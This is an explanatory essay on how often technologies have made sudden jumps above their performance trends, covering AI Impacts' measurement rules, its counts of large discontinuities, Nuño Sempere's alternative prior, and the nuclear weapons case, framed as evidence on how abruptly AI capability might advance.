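# How often technologies have made sudden large jumps, and what this says about AI

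## What a technological discontinuity is and how its size is measured

A technological discontinuity is an advance that puts a measure of performance far above its past trend. For example, the official airspeed record rose by an average of about 16 miles per hour a year through the first half of the twentieth century. In 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record about 300 miles per hour above that trend, a jump equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. These figures come from *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, one of 21 case studies by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence.

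People count such jumps mainly to learn what to expect from AI. They have long disagreed about whether AI systems will go from limited to very great ability abruptly or through many modest steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* follows the argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an abrupt change, and Paul Christiano, who expects a more gradual one but still gives a fast transition a chance of about one in three. If one advance carried a single developer far past everyone else, that developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its first release of the system might matter more than anything that came later. Both outcomes arguably require a large discontinuity, according to AI Impacts' 2018 page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches humans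 across most mental work). *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* later used that page's definition of a discontinuity to define "continuous takeoff".

Past technologies can supply a starting estimate of how likely a new one is to make a large jump. A base rate is how often an event occurs in a defined group of cases, called the reference class. Suppose 3 of 100 comparable technologies had made large jumps. Someone with no special knowledge of a new technology could start with a 3% chance that it will jump, then adjust that figure for evidence about the technology itself. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) takes this approach, using the frequency of past jumps as a baseline and facts about AI as the reason to depart from it. The main weakness is the choice of reference class. AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the frequencies it found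 give at best a loose upper bound for similar trends in general. Two analysts who agree on every past jump can also disagree about whether AI belongs with explosives, ships or other software.

A count needs a rule for recognising a jump as well, and the choice of rule changes the count considerably.

### Trends, records and growth

A measure, or metric, is any quantity that people can follow over time, such as the speed of the fastest aircraft or the price of a transistor. A trend is the series of best values that anyone had reached by each date on one measure, together with the line or curve that a researcher fits to it. Since a record stands until someone beats it, the series never gets worse and improves only in steps. Every new record is therefore a sudden change, but the interesting ones are much bigger than the earlier steps would suggest.

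Old records are often vague, so the researchers at AI Impacts enter the lowest value and the latest date consistent with them. If a value for 1909 was somewhere between 10 and 12, they enter 10. If an advance came at an unknown time between 2010 and 2015, they enter it in 2015. A low entry can make the next advance look bigger than it was, and the researchers may add a note where they think this affects the result.

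Most calculations are based on either linear growth, which adds the same amount each year, or exponential growth, which multiplies by the same factor each year. A measure that starts at 100 reaches 200 after a decade if it gains 10 units a year, and about 259 if it gains 10% a year. Taking the logarithm (ln for the natural logarithm) turns equal multiplications into equal additions, so an exponential trend becomes a straight line when its logarithms are plotted.

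Exponential progress is common, at very different speeds. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost histories for 66 technologies, which they chose mainly because data existed, and found a statistically significant improvement in 53 of them. In logarithmic terms the cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year, that of transistors by 50% and that of DNA sequencing by 84%. (A logarithmic rate of 50% a year means that the cost drops by about 39% each year. At low rates the two ways of counting nearly coincide.)

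### From a graph to a number of years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the project's procedure as of December 2019. The first step is to choose a measure, and one invention can affect many. A new cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, may change how much cotton a machine can clean per minute in a laboratory, how much a worker cleans in a day, what the cleaned cotton costs, or how many workers get hurt. One of these measures can jump without the others doing so. According to the magazine Discover, when the project offered money for examples, it asked for sources with "at least one time series of success on a particular metric".

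The researchers sort measures by how closely they track the purpose of the activity. A feature is a single desirable property, such as a ship's size. A performance proxy, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day, roughly measures what the activity is meant to achieve. A value proxy, such as the real price of books, approximates overall worth after costs. The researchers exclude measures constructed to show a jump, measures nobody cares about (their example is the number of live fish in Times Square), and measures closely related to one already known to jump, because jumps in these would be uninteresting.

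The researchers next choose the shape and starting date of the past trend. They treat it as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and they do not search for better-fitting curves. They usually treat a series as linear if it does not bend upward, and they lean toward exponential in doubtful cases. They repeat the decision at each data point, based on the history up to then. If a measure stayed flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, they might judge a point in 1992 against a straight line from 1967 rather than an exponential curve from 1900. They make these judgements by eye, and their choices can determine the result. For example, they credit the Great Eastern, a Victorian steamship, with a jump of about 400 years, but this shrinks to 11 or 13 years if ship sizes were following a hyperbolic curve, one whose growth rate keeps rising.

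The researchers calculate the rate as the average progress per year between the first and last points of the chosen stretch, rather than fitting a line through all the points. For exponential trends, this agrees with a well-tested forecasting method. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is last year's value plus a steady change and a random shock whose effect persists. Under that model, the natural estimate of the steady change is the average yearly change, which depends only on the two endpoints, and the natural forecast starts from the latest value. When Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts against the cost histories, the random walk did better on average than a fitted line, especially over short horizons.

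The last two steps convert the new gain into years of progress at the old rate and subtract the years that actually passed since the previous point. For a linear trend:

*size in years = (new value − old value) / yearly rate − elapsed years*

For an exponential trend the same calculation runs on logarithms:

*size in years = ln(new value / old value) / yearly growth rate − elapsed years*

Where progress means a fall, as with costs or travel times, the old and new values change places.

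In the project's own illustration, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the past rate, and subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. If the past trend was instead exponential, with the same pace at the 600 mark, it grew by one third of one percent a year. The natural logarithm of 800/600 is about 0.288, which equals 86 years of growth at that rate, so the discontinuity is about 81 years. It is smaller because exponential growth speeds up in absolute terms, and such a trend would be adding almost 2.7 units a year as it neared 800.

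A difference of 14 years hardly matters here, but the two formulas differ more when the jump is larger. If the new development had reached 6,000 units, the linear formula would give 2,695 years and the exponential formula about 686.

The choice of curve can also have the opposite effect. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent investigation, Nuño Sempere calculated both versions for the record time to travel around the Earth, a measure that AI Impacts' case studies do not cover.

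| Year | Change | Size if time falls linearly | Size if time falls exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | Later voyages after the first two | 203 years | 240 years |
| 1870 | Expeditions to liners and trains | 740 years | 1,986 years |
| 1931 | Ships and trains to aircraft | 11 years | 40.5 years |
| 1961 | Military aircraft to Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft | 1 year | 27.5 years |

Gagarin's orbit cut the record time for circling the Earth by 31 hours. On a linear trend of about 6 hours a year, that was worth some five years of progress, and about four years had passed since the last record, so the flight was unremarkable. On an exponential trend it was a discontinuity, because it reduced the time roughly eighteenfold, far more than the trend would have brought in four years. The exponential trend seems more sensible for this measure, since, as Sempere points out, a linear one would soon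 predict journeys of negative length. He regards the estimates as inexact and is most confident in the 1931 jump, which is larger than ten years under either trend.

### Rules that decide what counts

AI Impacts sorts jumps into two size classes. A moderate discontinuity is 10 to 100 years of progress at once, and a large discontinuity is at least 100 years. Both are called substantial discontinuities. Smaller jumps still fit the general definition, but AI Impacts doesn't include them in its counts. For example, it excludes the 2007 jump in the rating of the best chess program, which it estimates was a bit over five years ahead of trend.

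AI Impacts measures a point only if at least two earlier points exist, because a single value gives no rate. The researchers also exclude a point when its value is too ambiguous or when they suspect that earlier records are missing, though it may still help to establish the trend for later points. They leave out first appearances too, because every measure that begins at zero has one, and they are looking for jumps in progress already under way. For example, when a company sells its first scooter, the number of scooters of that brand goes from zero to one, and no number of years at the previous rate would have produced that increase.

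Another rule covers bursts of fast progress. After one fast point the researchers keep the old trend as their best guess, but after two in a row they usually accept that a faster period has begun and measure the third point against a new trend. For example, if a measure rises from 400 to 600 over a century, at 2 units a year, and then gains 40 units every year, the first fast year brings 20 years of progress at the old rate, which is a discontinuity of 19 years. By the next point the average rate since the start has risen to about 2.4 units a year, so another 40 units count as a discontinuity of about 16 years. At the third point the researchers would switch to the new rate of 40 units a year, and the measured discontinuity would be zero.

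The imaginary record thus contains two moderate discontinuities, although all that happened was a rate change, meaning a lasting change in how fast a measure improves. A level jump, by contrast, is a one-time step up, after which progress may continue at any rate. The formula picks up both, and the size in years does not distinguish between them. In the airspeed series, the 19-year jump of 1956 came at the start of a period, lasting until 1965, in which records rose by 129 miles per hour a year.

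The measured size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on where the trend begins, as land speed records show. Treating their whole history as one linear trend gives no discontinuity of more than ten years. AI Impacts preferred to divide the history into several linear trends, which gives four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, all from jet-propelled vehicles. Around the start of that burst, in the mid-1960s, the pace of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year. The single trend hides the burst because the fast records came so close together that none was far from the line between the first record and the latest one.

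A jump that only brings a measure back to its old trend does not count as a discontinuity. If the imaginary measure stalls at 600 for a hundred years and then reaches 800 in one step, the gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but 100 years have passed, so the discontinuity is zero. This is reasonable because an observer who trusted the old trend would have expected 800 by that date, though the step would still astonish someone who had lived through the stall, and the formula doesn't measure that. The rule is also fragile. If somebody had nudged the record to 601 in the year before the big step, the calculation would run from that point. Average progress over the whole 199 years would be about 1 unit a year, and the step would bring 199 units after a single year, so the discontinuity would be about 196 years instead of zero. A researcher may well notice such a case and treat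 it differently, but the formula itself does not correct for it.

Cases like this are one reason for the final rule, which counts a discontinuity as robust only if a researcher judged it to be a clear departure from a well-established trend. If the earlier points are few or widely scattered, any line through them is a weak guess, and a new point that misses it is not surprising. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that she made these judgements herself and that a more ambiguous trend requires a larger jump. She also says that much of the data seems at least somewhat unreliable and that the methods involve many judgements, but she expects the broad outlines to hold.

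Statistics can show why the length of the record matters so much. In the simplest version of Farmer and Lafond's model, the expected squared error of a forecast, in units of the variance of one year's random shock, is

*(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)*

where m is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate and τ is the number of years ahead. The term τ comes from shocks that pile up after the forecast, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated rate. The factor in front allows for the fact that the forecaster must estimate the size of the shocks too. For a forecast five years ahead from only five past changes, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is about 4.5 times the size of a normal year's shock. With fifty past changes it falls to about 2.4. A departure that would stand out against a long record can be quite ordinary against a short one. The project relied on a researcher's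 eye for this and ran no formal test of the kind, which is understandable when many of its series have only a handful of points spread over centuries, but it means that another careful person could draw the line elsewhere.

### Why jumps on fast trends look small in years

A year of progress is not a fixed amount of improvement. The exponential formula makes the relation exact. Let g be the yearly growth rate and compare the new value with the value that the trend predicted for the same date. The elapsed years then drop out:

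*size in years = ln(new value / expected value) / g*

On a trend with a continuous annual growth rate of g, a discontinuity of D years means that the new value is e^(gD) times the expected one, where e is about 2.718. The minimum for a moderate discontinuity is ten years of progress, which is a gain of 22% on a trend that grows 2% a year and a gain of 1,024-fold on a trend that doubles every year.

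The table below illustrates this for real technologies. The rates come from Farmer and Lafond's cost histories, and the other columns follow from the formula.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Cost reduction, relative to trend, that equals 10 years | Reduction that equals 100 years | Size of a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, United States | 2% | 1.2-fold | 7-fold | 115 years |
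| Solar modules | 10% | 2.7-fold | 22,000-fold | 23 years |
| Transistors | 50% | 150-fold | 5 × 10²¹-fold | 4.6 years |
| DNA sequencing | 84% | 4,400-fold | 3 × 10³⁶-fold | 2.7 years |

A method that made milk ten times cheaper than its trend implied would be a large discontinuity. The same improvement would be a moderate discontinuity in solar modules, and too small to be counted in transistors or DNA sequencing. A large discontinuity in transistors is practically impossible, because a single invention would have to cut their cost by a factor on the order of 10²¹.

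Linear trends work similarly. The Fairey Delta 2 beat the previous speed record by about 300 miles per hour, which equaled 19 years of progress when records were rising by 16 miles per hour a year. At the later rate of 129 miles per hour a year, the same margin would have equaled less than two and a half years of progress.

So a fast trend without discontinuities can still contain very large jumps. If a measure of AI ability doubled every year, a sudden 500-fold jump above its trend would equal about nine years of progress, which is below the threshold for a discontinuity. Judging an advance's effect on the world therefore requires the multiple as well as the years. Years are the better unit for judging warning time, since they measure how much earlier the advance arrived than the trend implied. The 500-fold jump would take away nine years of preparation, while a 22% gain on a slow trend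 would take away ten, even if it required little preparation.

Another reason to measure discontinuities in years is that faster trends are also noisier. Farmer and Lafond found that the size of the yearly random shocks rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, and a straight line through their data accounts for 87% of the variation between technologies. A typical shock was about 2% in milk and about 83% in DNA sequencing, both in logarithmic terms. If a discontinuity were defined as a 22% departure from trend, an ordinary year in DNA sequencing would often qualify, while milk would need a shock ten times its usual size. A departure equal to ten years of progress at the trend rate is about ten times the usual yearly shock in both. For these two series, at least, measuring in years comes much closer to treating fast and slow trends alike than measuring in percentages does.

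The size of a jump can also be measured by how long the rest of the world took to catch up. Sempere put the Great Eastern's lead at 41 years, because no ship exceeded its 1858 length until 1899. AI Impacts looked backward instead, and estimated that the advance would have taken about 400 years at the earlier rate of progress. The two figures also differ because AI Impacts used ships' weight and carrying capacity rather than their length. The backward-looking measure suits a study of surprise because it is the only one that can be calculated on the day an advance appears. It can run to centuries when earlier progress was slow, even if competitors would have reached the same point within a few decades.

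## How often large jumps have been found, and what base rate the counts support

By April 2020 AI Impacts had applied these rules to 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to syphilis deaths. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. If smaller and more doubtful jumps count as well, the figure is 20 trends, or 53%.

| | All substantial | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
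|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 16 (42%) | 12 (32%) |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

There are more discontinuities than events because a single event can cause a jump in several trends at once. The counts also fall quickly as the standard gets stricter. Grace says that 48 of the 63 events departed from trends too unclear to make the departure clearly remarkable.

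AI Impacts traces all 14 large robust discontinuities to ten events.

| Year | Event | Measure that jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Height of the tallest structure (three versions) | More than 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship Great Eastern | Carrying capacity and weight of ships | 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
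| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | The Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude reached by man-made means | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge, New York | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Energy released per weight of explosive | 7,000 |
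| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | 500 |
| 1987 | The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Five other events caused robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years, among them the Fairey Delta 2's speed record and the Burj Khalifa, a skyscraper in Dubai. Eighteen trends had no discontinuity of 10 years or more. They include the energy of particle accelerators, the capacity of cables under the Atlantic and the ratings of chess programs.

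### What the different rates measure

AI Impacts calculated the rate of jumps in several ways, dividing the count by a different quantity each time. The table gives its rates for large robust discontinuities.

| Rate | All trends | Trends with at least one | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trends | 32% | | Whether a trend has such a jump anywhere in the period examined |
| Jumps per year, averaged over trends | 0.1% | 0.2% | The chance of a jump in the coming year |
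| Share of new data points | 1.4% | 4.9% | The chance that the next record will be a jump |
| Share of total progress | 14% | 38% | The chance that a jump carries the measure past a particular level |

The 32% can't be used to estimate timing because some of the trends cover a few decades and others cover millennia. To get the yearly rate, the researchers divided the number of jumps in each trend by the years it covers, then averaged the results. They left out trends in which they had looked at only one development.

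They also calculated a pooled rate of about 0.02% a year by dividing all the jumps by all the years. Averaging the trends' separate rates can give a very different result from pooling. If one trend covers 100 years and another covers 10,000, and each has a single jump, their rates are 1% and 0.01% a year, which average to about 0.5%. Pooling them gives two jumps in 10,100 years, or about 0.02% a year. The average gives every trend equal weight, however short, while the pooled rate depends mostly on the longest trends.

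AI Impacts warns that thousands of years of poor early data heavily influence the pooled figure. AI Impacts also doesn't state which class of discontinuity the figure counts. If it counts the 14 large robust ones, the trends must cover about 70,000 years in total, and if it counts all 88, about 440,000 years. The longer span is more likely, since the project's altitude series alone starts around 350,000 BC. In that case, the pooled rate for large robust discontinuities would be about 0.003% a year.

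Neither number describes modern conditions well. Eleven of the 14 large robust discontinuities happened after 1800. The 38 trends together cover at most about 8,400 years of data from 1800 to 2020, and fewer if some series began later or ended sooner, so the pooled rate for that period was at least 0.13% a year. Better records may explain part of the concentration after 1800, as Grace notes, because a jump in a badly documented century is unlikely to qualify as robust. She saw no obvious rise in the rate of discontinuities within the period since 1800. Seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust discontinuities of either size had happened by 1960.

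The share of data points that are large jumps depends on how many small records survive. If historians found twice as many minor improvements in ship size, that share would fall by half, even though the history of shipbuilding was the same. The share of progress that came from large jumps is less sensitive to this. Suppose a measure rose from 0 to 100, and a single jump took it from 40 to 60. That jump might be one record out of fifty, but it accounts for 20% of the progress, and someone who cared only about when the measure passed a particular level would have had a 20% chance of seeing the jump carry it past that level. Across the trends, the share of progress averaged 14%, or 16% if progress is measured in logarithms. This is ten times the share of data points because each large jump covers much more progress than an ordinary record.

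### How selection affects the 32%

All these rates come from trends that people picked because they looked promising. AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions from questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts and readers. According to Discover, it offered readers between $50 and $500 for a strong example. The researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes and noted their subjects. Within each area, they favored measures that seemed likely to have jumped and had clear data that were easy to find. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. The researchers wanted to learn roughly how easy it is to find large discontinuities and in what circumstances they arise, not to measure their frequency in a well-defined group.

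Such a search can make large jumps look much more common than they are. If a trend with a large robust jump was twice as likely to enter the survey as a trend without one, the survey's 12 in 38 would correspond to about 19% of trends in general. If it was five times as likely, the figure would be about 8%, and if ten times, about 4%. Nobody has measured this ratio. Ten doesn't seem too high for a search that paid for examples and looked for abrupt graphs, though the researchers often investigated a suggested jump and found that it hadn't happened.

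AI Impacts therefore treats its result as only a loose upper bound. The bound applies to a single trend over a period of history like those in the survey, so the chance that at least one of many measures in a large field will jump could be higher.

The figure could be too low even as an upper bound, because the researchers may have missed jumps in the trends they examined. They studied some trends for only a limited period. For seven trends, Grace explains, data were usually so hard to find that the researchers mostly asked whether one particular development was discontinuous, and they found none that were. These seven count toward the total but had little chance of showing a discontinuity. Without them, the share of trends with a large robust discontinuity would be 12 of 31, or 39%. Only three of the measures approximated overall value after costs, and these were particularly hard to track,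 so the researchers could easily have missed a jump in one of them.

Grace came to think that discontinuities, especially large ones, were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed. Later the project received better suggestions and found many discontinuities where nobody had been looking for them, which persuaded her that its deliberate searches had not been very effective. If so, selection may have inflated the 32% figure less than the collection method suggests. But she also attributes part of the increase to more systematic calculation, which turned up many non-robust cases that don't look remarkable at a glance, and she is unsure how much those matter.

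### Thin records, overlapping measures and one person's judgement

A gap in the record can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a measure rose by 1 unit a year from 1700 to 1750, then by 10 units a year until 1790. If a record survived for every year, the first fast year would show ten years of progress at the old rate in one year, a discontinuity of nine years, and no later discontinuity would reach ten years. If no records survived between 1750 and 1790, the same history would show a single gain of 400 units. That is 400 years of progress at the old rate in 40 years, a discontinuity of 360 years.

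Two early cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like discontinuities of more than a thousand years each, but AI Impacts thinks that ignorance of earlier gins could easily explain them, and left them out of the 88. It kept other early cases, including balloon flights in 1784 and 1803, which count as altitude jumps of 1,032 and 1,693 years, though not as robust ones. Missing data therefore make the total of 88 less reliable than the list of ten events.

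Overlapping measures also inflate the raw counts. Columbus's second voyage accounts for three of the 88 discontinuities because it counts separately in the trends for passenger, message and military payload speed. Of the 14 large robust discontinuities, the Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three, and the Great Eastern and the first non-stop transatlantic flight account for two each. Because anyone can define arbitrarily many similar trends, Grace finds the number of events more interesting than the number of discontinuities. She considers the number of discontinuities more meaningful as a fraction of the trends examined.

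Merging related trends raises the share with a large robust discontinuity from 32% to 43% (nine of the 21 case studies), so this overlap did not inflate the 32%. The share rises because a whole area has more places for a jump to turn up than a single measure does, and because several of the trends without jumps were also closely related, such as three measures of particle accelerators. The overlap does mean that the 38 trends carry less information than 38 independent ones would. Even if 12 of 38 independent trends drawn at random had large robust discontinuities, a standard 95% interval for the true share would run from about 19% to 47%.

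Deciding which discontinuities are robust affects the result more than any of this. Grace's decisions reduced the large discontinuities from 39 to 14. She would not be surprised if closer study changed the list of robust events by one or two, but she would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three. Such a change would have a larger effect on the share of trends, because some events count in several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser is the only large robust discontinuity in three of the height trends, and it is measured against three earlier data points spread over thousands of years. Rejecting it would reduce the share from 32% to 24%. Also rejecting the Great Eastern, whose jump nearly disappears on a hyperbolic trend, would reduce the share to 18%.

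A more generous judge could have counted some of the excluded jumps as robust. In the trend for the tallest structure ever built, the Eiffel Tower represents nearly 10,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it does not count as robust because the record had barely risen for centuries and gave little idea of what to expect next. In the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time, the tower counts as a robust discontinuity of 54 years. Each of these decisions is sensible, but another researcher could have decided differently, and no second person scored the cases independently.

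### A sample that nobody picked for its jumps

In 2020 Nuño Sempere tried to remove the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (a prior is a starting probability, before any specific evidence). He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of articles on the history of technology. The list's editors presumably weren't thinking about sudden jumps, so the selection should be closer to random. He says the list may still favor technologies that come easily to mind or that matter in English-speaking countries.

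For each of the 50 technologies, he read mainly the Wikipedia article and judged whether the technology's history contained a discontinuity. He thought 19 did, 13 might, and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the jumps big, 9 medium and 11 small. The big ones include aviation, radar, printing, aluminium and the automobile, and they give a first estimate of 24% for the share of technologies with a big jump.

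Sempere wanted an estimate for all discontinuities, including those nobody had measured, so he did not require numbers. His labels therefore depend heavily on his own opinion, and he suspects that his interest in discontinuities leads him to see too many of them. He suggests averaging several people's assessments to reduce this bias.

His idea of a jump is also broader than that of AI Impacts. He counts radar because it improved so quickly during the Second World War, but it went through several versions, so a graph might well show rapid growth rather than a single jump. He counts the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, because its invention was itself the discontinuity, whereas AI Impacts leaves out first appearances. He counts the petroleum industry because it took off from about 1850, but that was growth in use, not performance. Because of these differences, readers can't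 use the 24% as it stands to estimate how often measured performance jumps.

To make the two surveys comparable, Sempere assumed that a thorough investigation would find a third of his 12 big discontinuities to be large and robust. That leaves 4 of 50, or 8%, which he later rounds to about 10%. The assumed fraction is close to the 32% from AI Impacts, but he never measured any of the 12. He also thinks the robustness test is too strict, because it excludes jumps that probably happened but left poor or ambiguous data. His example is the fall in book prices after the printing press arrived in Europe, which AI Impacts does not count as large and robust.

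The 24% is also uncertain because it comes from only 50 cases. Even if the technologies were a random sample and every label were correct, the 95% interval would run from about 14% to 37%.

### How long a technology waits for its first jump

Sempere next estimated a rate per year. The average time from the first mention of a technology to its first big discontinuity was 1,055 years, the same as AI Impacts' average, which implies a rate of about 0.1% a year. He considers this figure misleading because several of the technologies, including aluminium and aviation, have histories going back thousands of years. The earliest big jump he found was printing, in 1450, and the next wasn't until 1850. He therefore left out printing and measured each wait from 1750, which he took as the start of the Industrial Revolution, or from the beginning of the technology if that was later. The remaining 11 waits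 ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which implies a rate of about 1% a year.

This 1% applies only to technologies that have a big jump at some point, and nobody can know in advance which ones will. A rate for technologies in general must also count the years of technologies that never had one. If the 38 technologies without a big jump each had 150 years of history after 1750 (an assumption for illustration), the 11 jumps occurred over about 6,700 years of combined history, or around 0.16% a year.

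Treating an average wait as a constant yearly chance is also a simplification. Sempere notes that there might be a minimum wait after an invention, or that jumps might tend to come either within the inventor's generation or much later. Eleven cases are too few to show whether either pattern is real. They also exclude any technology that hasn't yet had its first big jump, so the true average wait is probably longer than 88 years.

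### The disagreement over the 8%

In a comment on Sempere's post, a researcher from AI Impacts said that 8% seemed reasonable but might be too high. The researcher described the project as a series of filters. People suggest some technologies out of all that exist, brief research narrows these to strong candidates, and measurement shows which of those jumped by more than ten years. A final check keeps the jumps that are especially large and not very sensitive to the method. On this account, the 32% is the share of strong candidates that passed both measurement and the final check, and Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that would have become strong candidates. If so, Sempere was right to multiply the two shares, which gives about 8%.

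The two lists shared eight cases, which allowed a small check of the assumed third. Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausibly big discontinuities and the other as a possible medium one. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of the eight, all large and robust. Ignoring the medium case, the researcher put the success rate at 42%, which suggests a third is too low. Applying the 42% rate to Sempere's 12 big discontinuities would give about 5 technologies in 50.

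The researcher thought the estimate was too high because Sempere's entries differ greatly in breadth. Robotics includes many technologies, while condoms are a single product. A broad field can easily contain a jump even if jumps are rare. For instance, if a field comprises 20 technologies and each has a 2% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one is about 33%. Using that 33% for a single technology would overstate its chance by a factor of more than sixteen. The same effect appears in the AI Impacts survey, where the share rises from 32% to 43% when the unit changes from trends to case studies.

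Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to worry about the difference between 32% and 42%. If the true rate were 32%, eight cases would yield exactly two successes 28% of the time and exactly three 27% of the time, so three was unremarkable, and he took it as a sign that he was roughly right. But three successes in eight would also be unremarkable if the true rate were 20% or 60%. AI Impacts also had its own reasons for studying these eight cases, so they were not a random sample from his list.

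He divided his technologies, partly by intuition, into 21 broad and 29 narrow ones. Big discontinuities were equally common in both groups, at 24%, so filtering by breadth made no visible difference to the figure his estimate depends on. But with 5 big discontinuities in one group and 7 in the other, the comparison could have missed a fairly large difference. Medium discontinuities were more common in the broad group, at 29% against 10%. He also pointed out that broad fields may attract more talent and money, and that a given percentage improvement may be harder to achieve in a larger field, such as aviation, than in a smaller one, such as candle making.

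Another commenter objected that, with enough archival research and enough variables to choose from, an analyst can find a graph on which almost any development looks continuous, even the Industrial Revolution, and doubted that such a finding would be very useful. Sempere replied that he had not worked this way, and that if he had, the 24% would be a lower bound, because he would have moved real jumps out of the big category. The objection applies more strongly to counts that depend on choosing a measure. But AI Impacts chose its measures partly because they looked likely to jump, which would tend to raise its count of jumps, not lower it.

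### A starting estimate

AI Impacts' average of 0.1% a year for large robust discontinuities amounts to about 1% over a decade and nearly 10% over a century, if the chance stays constant. Sempere reached a similar figure by combining a 10% chance that a technology ever makes such a jump with a 1% chance per year if it does. This gives 0.1% a year at first, about 1% over a decade and about 6% over a century.

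The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Sempere's 10% already relies on an assumption close to AI Impacts' own 32%, and his 1% comes from his broader category of jumps. The AI Impacts average has at least two errors. The choice of trends raises it and the long ancient stretches lower it, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel. If we know nothing else about a single measure of performance, 1% per decade is still a usable starting point, but the true figure could be several times higher or lower. The chance of a jump in at least one of many measures is greater, and so is the chance of a jump of only ten or twenty years.

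In 2020, Grace's list of open questions included what a more random sample of trends would look like. No such sample, measured by the same rules, seems to have appeared since. Farmer and Lafond's 66 cost histories would be a natural place to start, since nobody picked them for their jumps.

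## Jumps from a new physical principle: nuclear weapons and superconductors

We can learn more about which trends will jump, and why, from individual cases than from a base rate. Two of the ten events behind the large robust discontinuities came soon after discoveries in basic physics. Nuclear weapons used a source of energy that earlier explosives could not. The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 belonged to a family of materials whose unusual behavior physicists had discovered only the year before.

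### The size of the nuclear jump

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the work of one kilogram of that explosive. An explosive with a value of 2 therefore does the same work as TNT at half the weight. According to Grace, chemical explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 in roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945.

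That value is for Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026) puts its yield at 0.021 megatons, or 21,000 tons of TNT, so a value of 4,500 implies that the bomb weighed about 4.7 tons. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* counts the whole weight of the bomb but only the explosive material in conventional weapons, which slightly understates the jump.

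Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the electrons that hold atoms together. Fission splits the nucleus at the center of the atom, where much stronger forces act. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) includes a table from Wikipedia in which TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram and uranium about 81 million, some 17 million times as much. On these figures, a little over one kilogram of uranium would match Fat Man's energy if every nucleus split. Almost all of the bomb's weight added nothing to the energy from fission, but the bomb still released about 2,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the best chemical explosives.

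The rounded values show how much the size in years depends on the curve. If relative effectiveness grew exponentially, a fourfold rise in a thousand years is about 0.14% a year:

*ln(4,500 / 2) / 0.00139 ≈ 5,600 years*

If it grew linearly, it gained 0.0015 a year:

*(4,500 − 2) / 0.0015 ≈ 3 million years*

The few years since the previous record make no difference at this scale. AI Impacts assumes exponential growth and gets about 7,000 years, because its detailed data show slightly slower progress before 1945. It left out many improvements between the year 800 and 1942, but it checked that no earlier explosive beat the one it used as the last chemical record. Using other chemical explosives would hardly change the result, since early ones all had values of about 1 to 3.

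AI Impacts treats Fat Man as the first nuclear weapon, although the United States had used a less powerful bomb on Hiroshima three days earlier (Park, 2023, *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?*). If Fat Man had had the Hiroshima bomb's yield of about 15,000 tons, the exponential estimate would be only about 240 years lower.

Chemical explosives could never have matched a nuclear bomb, so none of these figures is an estimate of how long that would have taken. Improving at 0.14% a year, they would have caught up with hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel in Grace's table, in about 2,000 years, and the trend could not have continued past that point.

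### Why the jump was so large

Grace lists four features of nuclear weapons that might explain the jump: a new physical phenomenon, a mechanism with a threshold, late understanding and massive spending. All four were present in 1945, so we can't tell from this case alone how much each contributed. We can still ask what would have happened without each of them.

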